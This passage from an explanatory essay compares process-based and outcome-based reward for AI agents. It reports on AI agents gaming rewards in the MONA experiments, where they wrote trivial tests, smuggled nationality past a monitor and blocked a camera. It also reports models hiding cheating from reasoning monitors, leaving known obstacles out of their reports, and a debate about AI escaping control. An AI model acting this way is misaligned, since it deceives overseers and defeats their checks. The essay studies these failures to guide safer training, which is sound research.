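Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. Both methods used the same grades and rewards but differed in how far back a reward could reinforce the model's actions.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model solved programming problems. For each problem, it wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded the tests from 0 to 1, and was told to check whether they were valid and correct but not whether they covered the problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward had ten times the weight of the test grade. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and evaluated it on another 500, using thorough tests that it never saw. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer,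 because it was already too good at such problems for training to make much difference.

Ordinary training taught the agent to set itself easy tests. After about 500 training steps, when given a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its code returned the list unchanged and passed. Over ten training runs, agents trained this way earned high rewards on their own tests but did badly on the hidden tests. MONA agents did better on the hidden tests, despite earning lower rewards on their own.

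Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why MONA agents didn't write easy tests too. An easy test can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give it full marks. Lindner replied that the grader probably gave thorough tests slightly higher marks, even without instructions to do so. He also thought the model would start out writing reasonable tests, and that MONA would give it no incentive to stop. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removed the pressure towards easy tests, but the grader's scoring and the model's existing habits probably also contributed to the good tests.

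### Loan decisions that should ignore nationality

In the loan experiment, the same kind of model first summarised an invented application, leaving out the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. Another copy of the model monitored the summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

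In five training runs, agents with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although the monitor hardly ever flagged anything. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that nationality was affecting their decisions. The agents had learned to pass it from the summary to the decision in a form the monitor did not detect. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their scores.

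The summaries appeared to follow the required procedure, and the monitor graded them as if they did. Step grading combined with ordinary training therefore failed here, as it had in the test-writing experiment. A board could run into the same problem if it graded its adviser's reports for balance but also rewarded the adviser for profit.

A follow-up post, *MONA: Three Month Later* (2025), casts doubt on the idea that the penalty taught the agents to hide the information. In one experiment the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the result was almost the same. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model less likely to mention nationality in a loan decision. The monitor's grade thus had little effect either way, and the difference between the methods came from whether the reward for the decision was also used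 to train the summary.

### The blocked camera

In the camera experiment, the agent plays a game on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The researchers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, so it can score nearly twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

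The researchers varied how many moves ahead the training looked. With perfect approval and a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find a horizon that worked without leading to the hack.

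They also trained a neural network on the game. In one test, the network began with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. This suggests that MONA can correct a trick an agent has already learned as well as keep it from discovering one.

The overseer in this game was unusually good because the researchers computed its approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, which gave the best move in every position. Nobody has such a policy for designing a new bridge or planning a ten-year strategy.

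In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried a more realistic overseer. Two simple statistical models learned from examples to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The first two rows below come from the original researchers' released data, and the last is Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
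|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task well, or it might bring the hack back.

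### Approval computed from simulated results

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a form of approval that may sound more objective than an overseer's opinion. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer changed. This copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. Each update still covered only one step.

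Reward hacking returned, as the agents learned to write summaries that conveyed the applicant's nationality and the frozen copy acted on it. These summaries led to decisions with higher rewards, so they received more approval, although no overseer had read them and found them useful. Freezing the copy had stopped the agents from coordinating with their later selves, but they could still learn to influence the copy.

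Liang and colleagues had success using simulated results with chatbots that had been misleading shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues classify telling people what they want to hear as single-step reward hacking, which MONA doesn't prevent. They think it will be safer to address this in other ways, such as giving overseers better help, than to base approval on simulated results.

They describe six ways of producing approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. In the table, an overseer applies each one to a gusset plate.

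| Source of the approval | What the overseer does |
|---|---|
| The overseer's own plan | Asks whether this plate would help the overseer finish the bridge |
| The overseer's estimate of the step | Asks whether the plate looks useful if the agent carries on with the design |
| A stronger predictor | Asks a panel of forecasters how well the bridge will do |
| A simulation that the overseer completes | Finishes the design on a computer and sees how it performs |
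| A simulation that the agent completes | Lets the agent finish the design on a computer and sees how it performs |
| The real result | Has the bridge built and waits |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the overseer's own estimate of the step to be the right choice in many cases. This estimate lets the agent use plans that the overseer can understand but could not have devised. A stronger predictor is riskier because it may predict a high reward without revealing that the reward comes from a hack. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high score. In the follow-up post, the researchers say an overseer should use neither a highly accurate simulator nor a prediction market.

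The same concern applies to structural models that predict a bridge's condition in its fortieth year, since an agent can exploit their errors. The risk is lower when engineers use such a model only to check the agent's reasoning, provided they would question a good result that made no sense.

### Step size and other limits

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. Lindner told Filan that in the test-writing experiment, the agent sometimes wrote code that just listed the expected answers to its own tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these hacks are easier to detect than ones that span several steps. They advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Choosing the thickness of one plate might qualify, but a single step could also be a decision to build a factory abroad,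 which can commit the firm for a decade.

An overseer who looks ahead can also predict the wrong outcome. Filan raised an objection from Richard Ngo with Lindner, in which an AI writes the first paragraph of a book and the overseer expects the book to sell well, not realising that it will be propaganda for AI. By approving the paragraph, the overseer rewards the first step of a plan that they would reject if they understood it. The result on control incentives doesn't rule this out, because the agent still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval.

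The researchers also report an inconclusive experiment. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Bridge design could well be such a case.

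### Whether long-term aims can form anyway

MONA does not reward an agent for later gains, but Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree about how likely such an agent is to develop dangerous long-term goals.

Byrnes accepts that Karnofsky's version of process supervision solves one problem. Under outcome-based reward, an AI might acquire a little money or influence improperly, do its task better as a result, and earn a reward that makes it bolder next time. If reward never depends on real-world consequences, training can't reinforce this behavior.

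Byrnes objects that the AI will probably come to care about some of the future events it predicts while learning to propose steps an overseer will approve. To win approval, it has to predict what the overseer expects to happen, which is usually related to what will happen, so its own expectations about the future will tend to go along with its rewards. He concedes that training would correct an AI that gave up approval now for a later gain. Ordinarily, though, its long-term wishes would help it win approval for the next step, so training would strengthen them. Those wishes might conflict with winning approval only in an unfamiliar situation, such as a chance to escape human control, and by then a correction would be too late.

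Byrnes worries about this only if the AI does substantial thinking within each step. If it did very little, he would stop worrying but would doubt that it could do much useful work. He also assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as a human brain does, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

Karnofsky agrees that an AI could still acquire dangerous aims in this way. But he considers it "noticeably less likely" under process supervision than the danger of rewarding an AI for pursuing results nobody intended. He gives significant weight to the possibility that the problem never arises, even if researchers don't find a way to train an AI's motives directly. He has also suggested that an AI may be less likely to learn the wrong goal under process supervision than under outcome-based reward. Byrnes replies that this may be true, but it would only mean that outcome-based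 reward is even worse.

The MONA experiments don't settle the dispute, because they tested whether agents hacked their rewards, not what goals the agents would pursue in a new situation. In the follow-up post, the researchers acknowledge that MONA doesn't directly address models that learn the wrong goal. They think it may help indirectly by giving models less reason to hide their reasoning, which would make the models easier to control.

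In the bridge example, the developer would like the agent to have one long-term aim, that the bridge still be standing in forty years. Byrnes compares a perfectly myopic agent to an employee who, whenever they are about to send an email, believes that the world will end before it is sent and that only the boss's opinion of it will count. A designer like that would have no plans to deceive the city in 2066, but it would also not care whether the bridge was still standing, except to the extent that the overseer could tell from the drawings.

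## What experiments show about judging steps

An overseer who judges a bridge from its drawings can train a better designer only if grading individual steps improves the work, the overseer can recognise a good step before its results arrive, and the steps the agent writes down are the ones its design depends on. Researchers have tested all three conditions, but mostly on mathematics, text games and software, where answers come quickly.

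### Grading the working in school mathematics

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first full comparison of the two kinds of training on a task in ordinary language. The researchers trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter language model on school word problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions that people had written, so its training covered every step. Another saw only five worked examples and then trained on its own attempts that reached the right answer.

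Each copy then attempted every test problem 96 times. The researchers chose one attempt either by the most common answer or with a grader, a second language model that estimates how likely an attempt is to be right. They counted wrong final answers, and people checked how often a right answer came from an attempt with at least one wrong step.

| Training | Method of choosing an attempt | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
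|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating written solutions | Grader trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | Grader trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating written solutions | Grader trained on people's labels for each step | 14.1% | 3.5% |

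Rewarding the final answer produced nearly as many right answers as imitation, and it needed only a number for each problem instead of a full solution. But it also led to more faulty reasoning. In one example, a model calculating how many face masks someone uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total.

The grader trained on final answers turned out to be judging steps. Its judgments matched people's labels for the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than computing the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks a bad step can raise the score, for example when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

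One version of the experiment came close to training on foresight approval alone. The researchers treated each step as a separate episode. The model proposed 96 next steps, the step grader picked one, and the model later learned to imitate the solutions built this way. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, against 12.7% for a version in which a grader trained on final answers picked whole solutions. Judging steps therefore did about as well as using results, which would be good enough for a task like building a bridge, where the results aren't available.

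But the graders had help that a bridge's overseer would lack. The people who labelled the steps could see a correct solution, and the step grader began as a copy of the grader trained on final answers. Even with school arithmetic, the labellers often disagreed. The 11.4% in the first row is the average of 4.8%, which counts only mistakes both labellers saw, and 18.0%, which counts mistakes either one saw.

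### Harder problems and 800,000 labels

The next large test used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained graders from GPT-4 on competition mathematics. People labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This gave 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The grader's score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

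S = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps that each look 98% likely to be right scores about 0.82. If one of the ten drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.17.

The researchers then took 500 problems with 1,860 solutions each and had each grader pick the best solution. The step grader's choice was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the grader trained on answers.

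The two graders had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not quite fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with small models, using the large step grader in place of human labellers and training every small grader on the same solutions. Step grading did better at every amount of data.

This is good evidence that step labels make a better grader, at least in mathematics. It is weaker evidence about training agents, because the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the grader. The team also used final answers to choose what to label, mostly sending its labellers solutions that the current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. It estimated from experiments with small models that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. The I-35W bridge design was also convincing but wrong, and nobody could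 have selected it for review this way until the bridge collapsed in 2007.

### Why DeepSeek dropped step graders

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried step graders while developing R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. Its report on R1 lists them among its failed attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is right, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. Third, a model that trains against a learned grader finds ways to exploit it, so the developer has to keep retraining the grader. DeepSeek found that step graders helped to rank finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues used them, but in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation.

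*VeriGate* (2026) attributes the exploitation to how developers make such graders. A grader trained on imperfect labels makes systematic errors, and training a model with that grader steers the model towards those errors. The same could happen if a learned grader replaced an overseer in approving a bridge design or a strategy.

DeepSeek had an alternative to step graders because simple rules could immediately check R1's answers in mathematics and programming. The case against step graders is strong for those tasks. A developer training a strategy adviser has no such rules, and would have to accept the grader's weaknesses or find a judge that is harder to exploit.

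### A theorem about learning from totals

Theory has also weakened one argument for step grading. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under standard assumptions, learning from final results is only modestly harder than learning from step rewards. Researchers had commonly assumed that the gap becomes large as tasks get longer, because a single total gives little information about any one step.

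Their argument starts from the fact that totals from different attempts overlap. Suppose one attempt combines steps a and b and earns 0.5 in total, another combines a and c and earns 0.3, and a third combines b and c and earns 0.4. Nobody observed the value of a single step, but only one set of values fits: a is worth 0.2, b is worth 0.3 and c is worth 0.1. With many attempts, the method looks for the step rewards r̂ whose sums come closest to the observed totals:

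r̂ = the r that minimises Σ (r(τ) − R)²

Here τ is one attempt, r(τ) is the sum of the estimated rewards for its steps, and R is the total that somebody observed. A developer can then train on the estimated step rewards as if a person had supplied them. With high probability, the error this causes in judging any policy π is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|𝓡| / δ) / |D|)

H is the number of steps in an attempt, |D| is the number of attempts on record, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward rules, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage, which is how much more often π takes an action in a given situation than the agent that produced the records did. The number of attempts needed to hold the error fixed grows polynomially, as a fixed power of H. If H doubles and nothing else changes, a developer needs up to eight times as many attempts.

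The hard part of the proof was showing that C only has to cover single actions. For example, if an agent repeatedly fills in a form with twenty yes-or-no questions at random, any particular answer to one question appears in half the records, so C is 2. A particular set of twenty answers appears in about one in a million records. If the proof required examples of whole attempts, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the number of questions.

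For delayed consequences, the important quantity is |D|, the number of recorded attempts. Each record must include the attempt's total reward, so someone must already have seen how the attempt turned out. If a developer has a thousand new building designs but none has stood for forty years, |D| is zero for the fortieth year and the bound is infinite. H doesn't measure the delay either, because it counts decisions, and an agent can make thousands of them in the month before construction begins. The proof also assumes that the recorded situation and action determine the reward for each step, but a firm's profits depend on much that nobody records.

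The theorem therefore makes step grading look less necessary for credit assignment when results are plentiful. It does not affect the argument that a developer needs step grading because results come too late.

Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's advantage can serve as an ideal step reward. The advantage is how much an action raises the expected result above the agent's average from the same point. Estimating this, too, requires running attempts to the end.

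### Step rewards for agents in 2026

Much recent work on agents computes step rewards from results in this way. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that a step in mathematics is clearly right or wrong, but an agent's action often isn't, so trainers estimate the action's value from how the task ends.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, trained a critic, a network that predicts during an attempt how likely the attempt is to succeed. The credit for an action is the change in that likelihood, so if opening the right cupboard raises it from 40% to 60%, the action earns 0.2. Adding this credit to ordinary training improved on the other methods in most tests, by up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate. The tests included household tasks in a text game, simulated science experiments and an online shop.

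The researchers also tested how well an ordinary critic assigns credit. From the same point in a task, they tried several different actions, continued each one several times, and checked whether the critic had ranked the actions correctly. The critic did better than chance near the end of a task, but its ranking was nearly random far from the end. These tasks are short, and other researchers cap the household game at 50 actions. Assigning credit from results can evidently become unreliable within a few dozen steps, even when the result arrives every time.

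Another method grades an action by its immediate result. In *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave an action +1 if the household game's output showed that the agent had picked something up, and −1 if it showed that nothing had happened. They also penalized runs of actions that made no progress. Their smaller model finished 95.3% of the household tasks, compared with 92.7% for the best rival method. In the online shop, it did worse than the same rival, succeeding 75.9% of the time compared with 78.7%.

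Nobody has to wait to learn whether a cupboard opened. But Huo and colleagues use these grades only to adjust a reward that comes from the final result:

R̃ = w × R

R is the ordinary reward for the step, and w is a weight that rises with the step's grade. There is no R to multiply until the task ends.

Fewer projects grade steps without using any result. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a grader for agents that answer questions by searching documents. The grader judges whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *PRO-Step* notes that most research on step graders has been limited to formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is right. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses a program instead of a learned judge to check that each step meets a declared specification.

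Step scores also show progress that a final check misses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours for each of 77 computing tasks. On 30 of these, the average score was 0.221 when the agent got credit only for passing the final check, and 0.653 when it got credit for partial progress. The scores came from automatic tests against a working reference program, and the study used them to evaluate models, not to train them. A developer could train on such scores, but work that scores 65% for partial progress may still not function.

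Chen and colleagues warn that the step scores used to train agents and those used to test them may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. For example, an overseer who thinks gusset plates are unimportant will ignore them in both training and testing, and the agent's scores will improve anyway.

None of this work shows that an agent can learn to do long tasks well from an expert's judgement of its steps, without also being trained on results. The MONA experiments come closest, using an AI model or an already trained policy as the overseer.

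### Choosing between research proposals

Research is a useful place to test whether anyone can recognise a good step in advance, because researchers have to choose projects long before they know how they will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

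Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs in which one proposal beat the other by at least two points. They estimate that experts agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

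The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the experts' choice in 60% of the pairs. The other models' results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Some changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance although they were among the best models on general tests of agents, so skill at carrying out tasks doesn't seem to come with good judgement of this kind.

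With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes for each proposal, which is much less time than an engineer would have to review a bridge design. The commenter thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or help to form a considered opinion.

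The 77% also comes from the easiest cases, in which one researcher was sure and saw a wide gap. An overseer who grades every step must also judge the close cases, for which the 53% may be a better estimate. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the experts were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful research.

More overseers could help. If five overseers each choose the better of two steps 77% of the time, and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 92% of the time. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. Adding overseers helps much less when they share a blind spot. For example, the design firm and the public officials both approved the I-35W plates, so the second review added nothing.

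Other tests do compare models' output with later events. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents a field's research literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the field published in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human researchers. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches it adopted. In *TastyBench*, models did badly at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest. Both tests measure what other researchers did or noticed, which may differ from what was worth doing. The *TastyBench* team also suspects that citations are a flawed measure.

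### Forecasts that resolve within months

AI has done far better in forecasting contests, which score advance judgements against real events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, which is a reason to choose judges carefully before adding more.

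In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another AI came second, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Each season's cup has only about fifty questions, and Scott Alexander cautions in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck plays a large part in any such contest. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* draws a similar conclusion from a separate set of questions. Superforecasters are the people with the best forecasting records.

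These questions resolve within months. Hindustan Times also describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, so even the more skilled group's range was less than a year.

Overseeing an agent also differs from forecasting in that many forecasters can start from other people's opinions, such as a market price. An overseer judging a gusset plate has no such price. *The copier line* points out that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price that came with the question, and that none demonstrably beat it.

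A forecaster also predicts one future, while the manufacturer's board needs to compare two, building the factory abroad and staying at home. The board can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. And unlike an election, which doesn't adapt to its forecasters, an agent in training adapts its proposals to whatever its overseer approves.

The forecasting results are still encouraging for process-based reward, since an AI that predicts well over months could help a human overseer predict the early consequences of a step. But the results on research proposals suggest that this skill doesn't automatically carry over to choices whose value nobody can check soon.

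### Whether the written steps are the real ones

Even a good judge of a model's written steps is of limited use if those steps don't match the reasoning inside the network. Uesato and colleagues warned that they may not.

Later work found that grading a model's written reasoning can widen the gap between that reasoning and what the model does. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading a model's reasoning was a good way to catch it cheating on programming tasks. When training penalised signs of cheating in the reasoning, a model could learn to hide them and go on cheating. Process-based reward puts the same kind of pressure on whatever the overseer grades. A developer can reduce the risk by grading only the steps the agent proposes, as in Karnofsky's version, and using its private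 reasoning only as evidence.

Models may also be able to do a good deal of work without writing down any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a central estimate that GPT-6 Astra can complete, without written reasoning, tasks that take a person about seven hours, but the range runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit. If the central estimate is anywhere near right, the model could do a day's design work between two written steps.

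OpenAI acknowledges that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though it found this mainly in tests where the models were instructed to do so. It also says Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that developers also need ways to check a model without relying on its written reasoning.

How much it matters whether an agent gives its true reasons depends on what the overseer uses the steps for. An engineer can repeat a strength calculation for a bridge, and if the loads, method and arithmetic are sound, the plate is thick enough even if the agent chose it for some other reason. But an AI adviser's argument for building a factory abroad may be a list of plausible considerations, and a board that can't verify the conclusion has to trust that the adviser has given its true reasons.

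However, repeating the bridge calculations wouldn't reveal what the agent left out. In OpenAI's own tests, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both of the company's newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An overseer therefore has to check for missing calculations, and can do that reliably only where engineers already know which calculations are needed.

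### What a direct test would look like

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that give an answer within hours or, in forecasting, within months. A direct test would train agents on judgements of their steps, stop the training, and then wait to see how their work held up. Software would be a practical place to start, because faults that appear after a year are common enough to count. For the invoice agent it might go like this:

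1. Make three copies of one model. Train the first only on overseers' grades for its steps and the second only on whether its repairs pass the tests that day. Leave the third as it is.
2. Stop all training and assign real repairs to the three copies at random. Have overseers grade every repair without knowing which copy made it.
3. Wait a year and count the repairs that have caused a fault.
4. Take the repairs that passed every test on the first day. Pair each one that later failed with one that lasted, and count how often the overseers had given the lasting repair the higher grade.

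If 15% of one copy's repairs fail within a year and 10% of another's do, detecting the difference would take about 680 repairs from each copy, by the formula used earlier for comparing collapse rates. A score near 50% on the pairs in the last step would mean that the overseers saw nothing the tests had missed, so rewarding their approval would be unlikely to make repairs last.

A similar test could use bridge parts. Agents would design steel joints, engineers would grade the drawings, and a laboratory would build the joints and apply forty years' worth of truck loads in about 85 days. The test would compare the engineers' judgement with a late result that neither they nor the agents had seen, though it wouldn't cover rust or changes of use.

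To test judgments of the firm's strategy, researchers could begin with past decisions. In *DesignTaste* (2026), Pan and colleagues take decision points from engineering and research tasks and ask models to choose a course of action without knowing what followed. Researchers could do the same with firms' decisions from 2016, hiding what happened in the ten years since and checking whether an overseer's grades predicted the results better than the firms' first-year profits did. This would test the overseer, but it couldn't show whether training on those grades would produce a better adviser. Showing that would require firms willing to follow the adviser's recommendations for years and, by the earlier estimate, about 780 firm-years of data to detect an advantage of two percentage points.

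## When a procedure is a better guide than a result

Nobody has yet run such direct tests on AI agents, but employers and regulators have long had to choose between judging work by its results and by how people do it. Their experience suggests when each works better.

### Two questions about a task

Ouchi (1979) argues in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that a manager can monitor only workers' actions and the results of those actions. Which one to monitor depends on whether the manager can measure the results and whether anyone knows how the actions produce them.

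| | People know how actions produce the result | People don't know |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager can measure the result** | Apollo Moon programme: monitor either | Fashion boutique: monitor results |
| **The manager can't measure the result** | Tin-can plant: monitor behaviour | Research laboratory: neither works |

In a tin-can plant, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write such rules for a boutique's buyer, but the owner can measure sales, profit margins and markdowns on unsold dresses. In the Apollo programme, engineers could specify every step, and they could easily see whether a capsule had come back. Ouchi says an organisation that can check either the steps or the result will normally choose whichever is cheaper. But a single failed Moon landing would have cost so much that hundreds of ground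 controllers monitored each step.

In a research laboratory, no set of rules reliably leads to a discovery, and people may take fifty years to appreciate its value. Ouchi thinks a company with such a laboratory has to rely on what he calls "clan" control. The company hires people who have spent years absorbing the standards of their field, and encourages the seminars and journals that maintain those standards.

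A bridge is a better example of a hard-to-measure result than the tin-can plant, since anyone can pick up a can and see whether it leaks. Engineers can calculate the strength of a bridge joint, but they can't observe in advance how it will hold up in its fortieth year.

Judging work by its results saves a great deal of supervision when the results are easy to compare. At one company Ouchi studied, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. They could do this because they compared bids and rarely had to examine how each supplier worked.

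### Contracts for behaviour and for results

Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, tested a version of Ouchi's scheme on the pay of salespeople in 54 shops. A salary pays them for their behaviour, and a commission pays them for results. The best predictor of which one a shop used should be how "programmed" the job was, meaning how fully someone could specify the right behaviour in advance, and this did strongly predict the choice. However, the study didn't check whether the shops that followed the pattern made more money.

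Eisenhardt (1989), in *Agency Theory*, adds the effect of luck. A worker on commission loses money when a competitor opens next door, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept it. Contracts that pay for behaviour therefore become more attractive as results depend more on outside events, and also when results take a long time to measure.

Both conditions apply to the firm's ten-year strategy, but the strategy is also hard to specify in advance, which favours paying for results. Eisenhardt contrasts a shop cashier, whose job is highly programmed, with a technology entrepreneur, who is more likely to earn shares in the company. The theory gives the firm reasons to avoid both kinds of contract but no clear way to choose between them.

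An AI agent doesn't need extra pay for bearing the risk of bad luck, so this part of the theory doesn't carry over directly. But luck still makes results less useful for training.

Eisenhardt's account of company boards is closer to process-based reward. A board that knows a good deal about what its executives do can reward a well-conceived action, such as a risky research project with a high potential payoff, even if it fails. The manufacturer's board could treat its AI adviser the same way, provided the directors can tell a well-conceived plan from one that only sounds well-conceived.

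### Paying for what is easy to measure

Sometimes an employer should not base pay on a result even when it is available immediately, because pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

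One of their models concerns a contractor who renovates a house. The owner wants the work done carefully and quickly, but can measure only the speed. Suppose the contractor will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and divide the time as the owner asks. The weekly value of the work to the owner, in dollars, is

V = 100 × √(c × s)

where c is the hours spent on care and s the hours spent on speed. With 20 hours on each, V is $2,000. Now the owner adds a bonus for speed. The contractor works 50 hours and spends all of them on speed, so c is 0 and the work is worth nothing. Even a tiny bonus does this in the model, because an hour on speed now earns more than an hour on care and is no harder. The owner does best to pay a fixed wage.

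In most jobs, an hour on one task takes less than an hour from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus for that case. If the measurement is free of luck, their formula reduces to

α = B₁ − d × B₂

α is the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work, B₁ is what that hour is worth, and B₂ is what an extra hour of unmeasured work is worth. The hour of measured work displaces d hours of unmeasured work. Suppose an hour spent trimming steel from a bridge design saves the city $100, and an hour spent checking joints is worth $300. If an hour of trimming displaces six minutes of checking, the best bonus is 100 − 0.1 × 300, or $70. If it displaces half an hour, the formula gives −$50, so the city shouldn't reward savings at all.

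An employer who can check quality can safely pay for speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, and rare in home renovation. An employer can also split the job, so that one worker does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. A developer could train one AI to reduce the cost of a bridge in simulation and a second to check the joints, and engineers could judge how well the second one checks. But the first AI would still gain from any weak joint that the second one missed.

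The fixed wage works in the model because the contractor doesn't mind doing a certain amount of work and is willing to do what the owner asks. The equivalent for an AI agent is to leave the measurable result out of the reward. That helps only if the agent's earlier training, or an overseer's approval, gives it a reason to do careful work.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

Governments make the same choice when they write building rules. A prescriptive code specifies how to build, for example which timber to use and how to fix the cladding to it. A performance-based code specifies what the building must achieve, such as keeping water out, and leaves the method to the builder.

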